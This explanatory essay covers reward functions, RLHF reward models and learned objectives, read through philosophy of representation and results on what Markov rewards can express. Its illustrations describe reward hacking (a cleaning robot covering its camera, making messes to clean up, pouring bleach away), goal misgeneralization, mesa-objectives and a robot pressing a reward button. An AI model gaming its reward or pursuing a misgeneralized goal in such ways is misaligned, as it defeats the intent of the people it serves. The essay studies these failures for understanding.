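# What learned objectives and reward functions represent, and when they represent it well

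## Reward functions, learned objectives and the idea of representation

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or to the situation that results. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a system towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. The numbers stand in for a goal, such as a tidy house or a helpful answer. Training can also give the system an internal goal of its own, called a learned objective, which may differ from the goal the engineers intended.

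Both the rule and the learned objective seem to be about something, such as tidiness or helpfulness. Philosophers have long asked what makes one thing about another, usually when discussing thoughts, words and pictures. The question also matters to engineers in practice, because they can hardly call a system's goal wrong without some idea of what that goal is.

### Reinforcement learning in steps

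A robot that cleans a house illustrates how a reward function works. The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), where the robot cleans an office, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adapts it to a household. At any moment, the state of the house includes where the robot is, how much charge it has and where the dirt is. The robot picks an action, such as driving forward or switching on its vacuum. The house then changes, partly by chance. The reward function returns a number for that step, and the cycle repeats.

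The robot picks its actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. It learns by changing this policy in response to rewards. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent often cannot see the whole state and has to act on an observation, such as the view from where it stands in a maze. A cleaning robot with a camera likewise has to act on what the camera shows.

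A single step's reward is a poor guide to behaviour, since the robot may have to cross an empty hall before it reaches any dirt. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If the rewards are bounded, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the robot runs for ever. It also favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0, only r₀ counts.

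Murphy calculates the effect of this at γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, when it is 15 steps away, and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the last patch of dirt and nothing otherwise. The straight path takes 15 steps and runs through a vase, and the path around the vase takes 17. The straight path has the higher discounted reward, so the best policy breaks the vase. Amodei and colleagues also use a vase to make the general point that a reward for one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to everything else. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, and here even 0.1 would be enough. But a house contains too many things a robot could damage for a designer to list them all.

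Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average of its possible returns weighted by probability. A reward function therefore ranks every policy from best to worst, and this ranking is called the policy ordering. A policy at the top of the ordering is optimal, and there may be several. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) sets this out formally, with a reward function R(s, a, s′) that takes a state, an action and the next state and returns a real number.

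It is an open question how much of what people mean by a goal fits this format. Murphy cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Some goals do not fit a reward that depends only on the latest step. For example, an agent in the video game Minecraft may have the task of shearing a sheep to obtain wool, and a single frame rarely shows whether it has done so.

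### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many goals, nobody can write a satisfactory rule, but people can often still recognise good behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this ability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed non-experts pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the games' own reward functions, from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Some new behaviours took about an hour of human time to teach.

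The method has since become a standard part of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people are asked to compare outputs instead of scoring them because direct scores are inconsistent.

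A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a piece of behaviour and returns a score. The link between scores and choices is a simple formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states for two outputs A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a reward model for the cleaning robot gives clip A a score of 3 and clip B a score of 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers A is 0.88. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the owner's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the owner picks A and about 2.13 if the owner picks B, in which case the training algorithm raises B's score and lowers A's. After many comparisons, the scores reproduce the owner's choices fairly well, and the algorithm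 that trains the policy can then query the model millions of times without asking the owner.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the fitted reward model as a surrogate for an unknown human reward. The usual method for training language models maximises this surrogate reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Another method, direct preference optimisation, fits no separate reward model. It expresses differences in reward in terms of the policy's probabilities and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

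### Four things called "the objective"

Several different things have now appeared that an engineer might call "the objective", and the robot shows how far apart they can come.

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to bring about. For the robot, it is something like a clean house, with the family's belongings intact and nothing thrown away that anyone wanted to keep. This objective is less definite than it looks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that intentions are not directly observable, and that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If the family tells the robot to clear the living room floor while a half-finished jigsaw lies on it, the instruction differs from the outcome they would endorse.

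The specified reward is the reward function that the designers write down or adopt for training. A program cannot measure "a clean house", so suppose they give the robot a point for every step at which its camera detects no mess. Amodei and colleagues observe that such a robot might close its eyes, which the household robot could do by dropping a towel over itself. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans up is no better, since it can then get more points by making messes. The designers might instead notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach. It may then pour the bleach down the drain. Each of these is a proxy reward, used in place of one that would express the intended objective exactly. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the whole alignment problem as the gap between such a proxy and the objective that people actually care about.

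Instead of writing a rule, the designers can have the family compare clips, then fit a reward model to the choices. This can also go wrong because the family judges only what the clips show, and a floor with dust under the rug looks the same as a clean one. A reward model that scores both alike fits the family's choices perfectly. Lambert therefore calls reward models proxies for the true objective. Once the designers train the robot on such a model, it serves as the specified reward, but nobody wrote it down, and finding out what it rewards takes some investigation.

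The learned objective is the goal, if any, that the trained system's own processing represents and pursues. If everything on the floor of the training house was rubbish, a robot that removes rubbish and a robot that removes whatever is on the floor would earn exactly the same reward. In a house where someone has dropped a phone on the floor, the second robot would still work competently, but it would throw the phone away. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar toy case, in which every door in the training mazes is red and the agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things.

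This has happened in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a video game experiment in which an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The agent instead learned to go to the end of the level, which had correlated closely with getting the coin during training. There was nothing wrong with the reward, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this kind of failure as distinct from those caused by a badly specified reward, though the two can produce similar behaviour.

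Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion used in training the "base objective" and a learned objective the "mesa-objective". "Outer alignment" means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and "inner alignment" means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. They also point out that once training ends, what the system does no longer depends on the base objective. If the designers correct the robot's reward function after training stops, the robot behaves exactly as before.

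The definition says "if any" because, for Hubinger and colleagues, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it pursues no objective. A robot vacuum that just turns whenever it meets a wall is much the same. An observer could still work out an objective that the vacuum's behaviour maximises, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective, but the observer would learn little from it about what is going on inside the vacuum. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broader category, "internally-represented goals", which includes both explicitly learned reward models and implicit representations that play an analogous role.

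### Vehicle, content and target

Talk of goals "represented inside" a system borrows from the philosophy of mind. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2013) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical state or structure that plays the causal role, from its content, which is what it means. In her example, an adding machine goes into one physical state, then another, and these cause it to go into a third. Under a suitable mapping, the first two states stand for numbers and the third stands for their sum. The states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. As Egan remarks, though, such mappings are easy to find, and many philosophers require a more robust relation to the world before they grant that a state represents anything.

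With a paper map, the vehicle is the ink on paper, and the content includes the claim that the river runs north of the station. A third notion, the target, is what the vehicle is supposed to represent on a given occasion. If a driver lost in Sheffield uses a map of Leeds, the map's content is Leeds and its target is Sheffield. Even if the map is accurate about Leeds, it misrepresents on this occasion because its content and target do not match.

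A map has descriptive content, which concerns how things are, while a shopping list has directive content, which concerns what to bring about. The two kinds differ in what should change when the content doesn't match the world. If a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, somebody should correct the map, but if milk is on the list and not in the basket, the shopper should get milk. A thermostat has both kinds of content. Its thermometer reading of 17 degrees is descriptive, and its dial setting of 20 is directive.

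Directive content has a satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that must hold for the desire, command or goal to be fulfilled. The dial's condition is met when the room is at 20 degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that people judge beliefs true or false, desires satisfied or unsatisfied, and motor instructions correctly or incorrectly executed, and that in each case the verdict depends partly on the content. A directive can go unsatisfied without being faulty. The shopping list is still the right list if the shop is shut and nothing gets bought, but it is the wrong list if it has milk on it when the household needed flour.

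In the robot, one candidate for a vehicle is the line of code that adds a point when the camera detects no mess. Its content, if a reward function has content at all, seems to be something like "no mess in view", and its target is the clean and undamaged house the family wanted. The vehicle of a learned objective would be a pattern of activity in a neural network, which nobody wrote and whose content nobody can read directly.

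Representational success is a match between content and target. Task success is good results, judged by the intended objective. Neither guarantees the other. The camera reward has the wrong content, but a robot that cannot cover its lens or hide a mess might still clean well under it. Conversely, the designers could find a reward that matches their intention exactly, giving one point when the whole house is clean and nothing is lost or broken, and still get a useless robot. An untrained robot would almost never earn the point, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Murphy describes this as the problem of sparse reward, which can arise even when the reward function is correct.

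There is also disagreement among philosophers and engineers about what kind of thing an objective's content is. On one view, it is an exact condition, so only a room at exactly 20 degrees satisfies a thermostat set to 20. On the other, it depends on what the objective tracks well enough for its task, which for a living-room thermostat might be a temperature range a degree or two wide.

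## The target of an objective and its content

An objective can be the wrong one whether its content is exact or approximate. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) develops a philosophical account of representation by asking what representation must be like for error to be possible.

### Error as a mismatch

Cummins's main example is a program playing a chess endgame. To judge a sequence of moves, the program needs a description of the position they would produce. It builds a grid that lists which piece is on which square, but the grid describes a different position, which is a stalemate. The program therefore treats the moves as leading to stalemate, rejects its own move in the sequence and concedes a draw.

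The grid's target is the position after the moves, and its content is the position it describes. Cummins defines error as what occurs when the target does not satisfy the content. The same grid would have been correct if the program had built it when the pieces were in the position it describes.

The grid's job at that point in the program and the actual state of the board together determine its target. Cummins imagines a variable named CURRENT_POSITION. The program treats whatever grid is stored there as the current position, even if the grid describes a different one. Cummins remarks that programmers name variables after their targets, which can mislead someone reading the code for a reward function. An engineer might name a variable "cleanliness" because that is its intended target, when its content is a count of dark pixels in a camera image.

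Error is also different from falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same is true of letters in pronounceable non-words. When an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student remembers only the part about words. This answer is true, but it is an error because a better description would include non-words. Cummins notes that falsehood is normal in goals, which, like the shopping list, can be right while unfulfilled. A goal can also be fulfilled and still be the wrong one. If a family wants a clean house, a robot whose goal is an empty floor has the wrong goal even on a day when the floor is empty.

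### Why error needs content that use does not fix

Many philosophers think that a representation gets its content from the way a system uses it. The chapters of Cummins's book that begin with *More about Error* argue that such theories leave no room for error. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A representation is in error when its target does not satisfy its content.
2. Error is therefore possible only if target and content can vary independently.
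3. To use a representation is to apply it to a target.
4. If a system's use of a representation fixed its content, the content would follow the target wherever the system applied it, and no use could be a misuse.
5. Systems do misuse representations, and explanations of their behaviour depend on this.
6. So something other than use fixes content.

Suppose the chess program blunders. If the program's use of the grid determines what the grid means, then the grid means the position the program applied it to, so the program made no blunder. On this view, it was perfectly playing a different game, which Cummins calls "schess".

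To answer this objection by counting only correct uses, the theory would have to define them without appealing to content, and Cummins thinks every attempt to do so fails. Correct uses can't be the rational ones, because what is rational for a system depends partly on what it can represent. They can't be the uses that remain once we set aside breakdowns and limited memory, because good reasoning often goes wrong on misleading information. And they can't be the uses that help an animal survive, because a trout may feed well and with little effort by treating every small dark speck as an insect, even though many of the specks are not insects.

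One could also reject premise 5 and give up on misrepresentation. Cummins objects that if someone gives Sherlock Holmes false facts, Holmes will name the wrong culprit even though he reasons flawlessly, and without misrepresentation we would have to blame his reasoning. A robot that throws away a phone raises the same issue. It may have the goal of clearing the floor, or it may have the goal of removing rubbish and mistake the phone for rubbish. An engineer who knows only that the robot throws away phones can't yet tell whether to change its goal or improve its recognition.

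Separating content from use also lets Cummins distinguish accuracy from effectiveness. A field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks has poor representational success, but it can still have good task success, because a fast, jumpy recognition system may protect it better than a slow, accurate one.

The argument has less force for AI systems in one respect. A robot's designers supply a target from outside, so a theory that infers the robot's goal from its behaviour can still find that this goal differs from what they wanted. Such a theory has more trouble with the phone, where it must distinguish a wrong goal from a right goal pursued badly. Cummins also leaves a role for use. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, Cummins (1992) rejects the theory that a representation's content is its role in a system's reasoning, but says it is plausible as a theory of targets.

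### Millikan's criticism

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose theory is one of those Cummins attacks, replies in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that the two theories have the same ingredients. In both, a representation shares its structure with what it represents, and a function, such as one given by natural selection, determines what it ought to represent. She doubts that Cummins's changes are improvements.

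Cummins holds that content comes from shared structure, or isomorphism, rather than from use. On his view, a map represents a city because the layout of its marks corresponds to the layout of the streets. Millikan's main objection is that shared structure is too easy to find. Anyone who can choose freely which parts of a thing to count, and which relations between them, can match it to almost anything. The grid in the chess program, for example, could be read as standing for any chess position.

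The grid can't be called wrong unless there is a rule for reading it. Millikan thinks the rule comes from the part of the system that uses the grid, specifically from how natural selection or learning designed that part to read such things. Cummins leaves this out, and Millikan points out that, on his account, a representation could be correct even though the system that tried to use it broke down, as might happen with a map held upside down.

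Millikan also objects to the order in which Cummins builds up a goal. In Cummins's account, a representation first acquires its content and target, and then the system treats the result as a belief or a desire. Millikan holds that representations of facts and of directions get their content by different principles, so we have to know which kind a representation is before we can say what it represents.

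Millikan seems right that structure alone is not enough to determine content. A table that assigns 5 to a clean house and 2 to a dirty one favours cleanliness if the algorithm maximises the numbers, and dirt if it minimises them. But much of Cummins's argument stands, because it still rules out a theory on which every actual use counts towards content. Millikan appeals instead to the use for which selection or learning designed a system, and a system can depart from its design on any particular occasion.

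### Who sets the target

A specified reward gets its target from the people who write or adopt it. Cummins says that when someone uses a representation deliberately, its target is what that person intends to represent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction, using a designer named Alice and a learning agent named Bob. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get Bob to do it. What the task is and which signal would convey it to Bob are separate questions. Alice may know every detail of the environment while Bob perceives very little of it.

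Nobody writes a learned objective, so its target is less obvious. It could again be the intended objective, since the designers set up the training to get a system that pursues it. Or it could be whatever the training selected for, just as one might say that a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so.

The meaning of "misaligned" changes accordingly. A specified reward is misaligned if its content differs from what the designers had in mind, as the camera reward's does, even before any robot has trained on it. If a robot then trains on this reward and acquires the goal of keeping mess out of its camera's view, that goal is exactly what training selected for, but it is misaligned with the designers' intention.

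A learned goal can also match the intention but not the reward. For example, a robot that cannot cover its lens or hide any mess might train on the same reward and acquire the goal of a clean house. Hubinger and colleagues define "inner alignment" relative to the reward, so by their definition this robot would be a failure, though the family would presumably be happy with it.

What training selected for can also be indefinite. In the house with only rubbish on the floor, training favoured removing rubbish and clearing the floor equally. Cummins, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, raises the same difficulty for biological theories. If flies and small dark particles occur together closely enough in a frog's surroundings, natural selection does not determine which of them the frog's visual system represents. The intention of the robot's designers is more definite, because they wanted the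 robot to leave phones alone. Their intention also has gaps, as the family's half-finished jigsaw showed, but it is usually the standard people have in mind when they worry about what an AI system will do.

### Forced and unforced error

An objective may miss its target because the wrong one was chosen or because none of the available objectives was right. *More about Error* draws this distinction for representations in general. A system applies a representation to a target, choosing from a stock of possible representations called its scheme. An error is forced if nothing in the scheme represents the target, and unforced if something does but the system picked something else.

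A cartographer with only three colours will make forced errors, because some maps need four to give neighbouring territories different colours. A zoologist who knows about voles but mistakes one for a mouse makes an unforced error. Cummins also mentions failing to exploit an adequate scheme. For example, English grammar allows clauses inside clauses without limit, but people lose track at a depth of about three.

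All of this also applies to rewards. The designer who forgot to penalise a robot for breaking a vase made an avoidable mistake, because a reward with the penalty was available. But if the reward may depend only on the camera image, every possible reward gives a house with dust under the rug the same score as a clean one. Changing the formula cannot fix this, though adding a dust sensor might. In other cases, a reward that expresses the intention exactly may exist but be too complicated for any engineer to write down.

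*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) applies this way of thinking to reinforcement learning. It treats a reward function as syntax and examines whether that syntax can express the content of a given preference. The most common type of reward function provably cannot express some preferences.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state. It takes no account of how the agent got there. Abel and colleagues ask which tasks such a reward can express, and they define three kinds of task:

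- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy has less.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might mark some policies as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid, without ranking the rest. The expected returns must respect whatever ranking she gives.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in one run, here of a fixed length. An example is to reach the goal safely in less than thirty steps, or failing that to reach a subgoal in less than twenty.

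Naming a goal leaves out much of an objective's content. For example, in a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal" does not determine whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Similarly, suppose a robot moves between the kitchen and the hall and mops each with lemon or lavender fluid. The family wants the two rooms to smell different but doesn't mind which room gets which scent.

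A Markov reward for this robot consists of four numbers. Let k₁ and k₂ be the rewards for lemon and lavender in the kitchen, and h₁ and h₂ the rewards for lemon and lavender in the hall. The robot starts in the kitchen, and γ is the discount factor.

| Kitchen | Hall | Discounted reward for one round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Lavender | k₁ + γh₂ | Yes |
| Lavender | Lemon | k₂ + γh₁ | Yes |
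| Lemon | Lemon | k₁ + γh₁ | No |
| Lavender | Lavender | k₂ + γh₂ | No |

Later rounds repeat the same rewards at a discount, so one round is enough to rank the policies. The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to k₁ + k₂ + γ(h₁ + h₂), and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat both unacceptable ones, because their sum would then be larger. If the reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones must tie with them. This holds for any γ.

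The reward scores each room separately, but the family cares about the combination. The same example shows that each of the three kinds of task includes one that such a reward cannot express, because a set of acceptable policies is a simple ordering of policies, and the argument about sums also applies to two-step trajectories.

Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state always earn the same reward, so no reward function can favor one over another. This counterexample is easier to dismiss, because the policies never lead to different behavior.

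"Always go in the same direction" is a more natural task that no Markovian reward can express. In a grid, the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must also be optimal. If always left and always up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions in every square, so a robot that zigzags between them does just as well. A reward could easily make any one direction optimal, but it can't make all four optimal while ruling out mixtures.

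Skalse and Abate also consider the task "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability". A reward function can make this policy one of several optimal policies, but never the only one. The policy's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards for the three moves, so always playing the move with the highest expected reward does at least as well.

These results depend on what counts as a task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. So if the task is to behave in one particular way, some reward function always represents it. Skalse and Abate think this standard is too weak because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward function must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

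Abel and colleagues tested how often the problem arises by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't much resemble tasks that anyone would set, so the results are weak evidence of how often designers will meet the problem in practice.

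Some tasks can be expressed only under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as they all rank above the unacceptable ones. Suppose that the family accepts any combination of scents except lavender in both rooms. No reward can make the three acceptable policies exactly equal and the fourth worse, but a reward for lemon in each room puts all three above the fourth. Abel and colleagues count this as a weaker way of expressing the task. The looser standard doesn't help the family that wants different scents, because the argument about sums applies even when the acceptable policies are unequal.

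Given a finite environment and a task, Alice can use an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But she has to know the environment. For some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. An error that she could avoid for a robot in one house may therefore be unavoidable if the robot has to work in many houses.

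Skalse and Abate extend the list to goals that designers might well have:

- **Several objectives at once.** Suppose a robot has one reward for cleanliness and another for safety. A single Markov reward can rank policies only by a weighted sum of the two. It can't judge the robot by whichever it does worse at, unless the same one is always worse.
- **Caution about risk.** A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can build in the standard forms of risk aversion across all trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores.
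- **Keeping options open.** "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the robot could do. In a known house, the designer can work out which states allow a return and write a reward accordingly, but no single reward does this for every house.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward, looks false in the face of these examples. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither accept nor reject it. They prove exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Their preferences are between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that yield one history or another. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

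- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
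- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They already guarantee a utility, a number for each whole history whose expected value ranks the gambles. One could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility that it brings, but computing it might require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes this need. With it, the utility u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

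u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for that step alone, and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The theorem also has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The preferences of the family that wants different scents violate the fifth axiom. If the robot has just used lemon in the kitchen, they prefer lavender in the hall, and if it has just used lavender, they prefer lemon. The first step reverses their preference, whereas a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or cancel a preference but can't reverse it. The counterexample with the unreachable state violates a different assumption. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with the same consequences are equally good, but that task ranks one such policy above another.

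Designers who write a reward therefore commit themselves to all five axioms, whether or not their goal obeys them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness in particular, because some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. A family may likewise have no view on how much dust is worth an undisturbed nap. Any reward that covers both implies an exchange rate between them, so it has content that the intention lacks.

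The theorem also assumes that a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a way the hypothesis was not meant to cover.

### Richer states

Some of the counterexamples disappear if the state contains more information. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the two-action example this way in 2022. In the household version, the state could include the fluid the robot used last, and the robot could earn a point whenever it switches fluids. It would then alternate between lemon and lavender from room to room, so each room would always get the same scent and the two rooms would get different ones. Similarly, a robot in a grid can earn a point for each move that repeats its last direction. Bowling and colleagues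 say that a larger state can also handle a case of risk aversion in which the best choice depends on an earlier reward.

In Cummins's terms, the designers have changed the scheme. A reward that depends only on the room and the fluid cannot represent "use different scents" correctly, so the error is forced, but letting the reward also depend on the previous fluid removes the error. Abel and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the reply because they had fixed the states in advance, as part of the environment.

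Adding information to the state doesn't solve every problem. It can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because the average of the three expected rewards never exceeds the largest of them. It also can't create a preference between dust and naps if the family has none.

Including past directions in the state also multiplies the number of states. A grid of 100 squares has 400 states if each includes the last of four directions, and more than 100 million if each includes the last ten. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Cummins notes that forced errors can be hard to correct because a new scheme requires changing the system's architecture, and this applies to the robot too. If its reward depends on its last direction and it keeps no record of that direction, the same move from the same square will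 earn a point at one time and nothing at another, and the robot will be unable to detect why.

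## What a reward function says, and to whom

Suppose Alice writes a reward function to get Bob, a robot, to do a task. In most training, Bob never reads the function, even though Alice seems to be sending it as a message. A learning algorithm uses the number the function returns to adjust Bob, which may have no access to that number, let alone the formula behind it. So it is an open question whether a reward function represents a goal at all, and if it does, for whom.

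What a reward function represents depends on what people use it for. The philosopher Patrick Butlin notes in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that standard theory gives it two roles. It defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises reward, and it describes the feedback an agent receives from its environment. Learning from human comparisons adds a third role, since a reward model estimates what people prefer. A single function can serve as a specification, an estimate and a training signal, and it may represent something different in each role.

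### Directive and descriptive content

As a specification, a reward function has directive content, much as a shopping list does. The designers give it this content, and it would have the same content even if nobody ever trained a robot.

A reward at work inside a training system is harder to classify, because it can have its effects without anyone understanding it. Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers definitions that don't rely on an interpreter. They start from a system's task functions, which are outcomes that it produces robustly and that selection, training or design has favoured. A component of the system has content if its link to some condition directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. For a component R that correlates with a condition C:

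- **Directive content.** If R's producing C is part of the explanation, R has the content "produce C".
- **Descriptive content.** If C's obtaining when R occurs is part of the explanation, and this part does not go via R's producing C, R has the content "C obtains".

Without the proviso in the definition of descriptive content, every directive would also count as a description. For example, an animal's internal command to get sugar makes the animal more likely to get sugar, but that doesn't make the command a description.

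Some states have both directive and descriptive content. Shea's example is a motor command to hold out the right arm. Its directive content is "raise the right arm". Other parts of the motor system also respond to the command by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis, before sensory feedback from the arm's movement arrives. This keeps the body upright because the arm is about to go up, and it would work just as well if the signal had only detected the coming movement instead of causing it. So the command also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be up. Philosophers call such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A honeybee's dance is another example, since it both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

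These definitions fit a reward model quite well. We can treat the model that gives clip A a score of 3 and clip B a score of 1 as part of one system with the training algorithm and the robot. The designers built this system to produce behaviour the family likes. Training works partly because the family does tend to prefer A, and the scores didn't cause that preference. The scores therefore have the descriptive content that the family would choose A over B with probability 0.88. They also have directive content, because the algorithm uses them to make the robot behave more as it did in clip A. If the engineers had used the same model only to predict the family's choices, it would have had only the descriptive content.

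Either of the two contents can be wrong while the other is right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a common way this happens. Reward functions often mix people's terminal goals, which they value for themselves, with instrumental goals, which they value as means to something else. Suppose the family prefers clips in which the robot uses bleach, because they believe bleach cleans floors. A reward model that scores those clips highly describes the family's preferences correctly. But when it is used in training, it rewards the robot for using bleach whether or not the floor gets any cleaner.

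### What the training signal changes

A system trained with a reward need not contain any representation of that reward. Suppose a robot has one adjustable number, w, and turns left with probability σ(w), where σ is the function from the reward model's formula. At first w is 0, so the robot turns left half the time. It turns left, finds some dirt and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to reward, then adds the reward multiplied by 1 − σ(w) to w, if the step size is 1. Now w is 0.5, and the robot turns left 62% of the time. If it turns left and finds dirt again, the same update raises w to about 0.88 and the probability of turning left to 71%. The rewards have changed the robot's behaviour, but only by changing w, which does not represent reward.

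Other learners do keep estimates of reward. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. Once a monkey has learned that a light or sound precedes a squirt of juice, these neurons fire more at the signal and don't respond to the juice. If the juice doesn't arrive, they fire less at the moment it was due. If juice arrives without the signal, they fire more.

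Shea (2014) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that these signals represent other representations. Shea's test is whether a signal's correctness depends on another representation's content. "This map is torn" is about a map but fails the test, whereas "this map puts the river too far north" passes. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.6 from an action and gets 1. The error signal of 0.4 has the descriptive content that the estimate was 0.4 too low, and the directive content that the estimate should go up in proportion to the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.64.

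This might seem to put things in the wrong order, since a signal can't be about an estimate's content unless the estimate already has some. Pain and Mann (2024) reply in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* that how a representation gets its content is a separate question from what keeps it accurate. They extend Shea's argument to brains that constantly predict their sensory input. In their theory, a model of the world gets its content by resembling the world in structure, and error signals then correct the model.

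If Shea is right, a training signal's directive content can be quite different from the designers' goal. The error signal directs the learner to revise an estimate, not to get juice. The argument applies only to learners that have an estimate to revise. The robot with one number has none, so its reward is not about any other representation.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in a 2022 essay that reward is not what trained agents optimise. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. The argument that training won't usually produce one runs as follows:

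1. Reward acts on a network through credit assignment, the process that works out which decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations.
2. While a robot is putting rubbish in a bin, the processing that guides it concerns rubbish and bins rather than reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens the robot's routines for recognising, picking up and binning rubbish.
4. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a certain button delivers the reward. It judges this plan by the motives it already has, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin.
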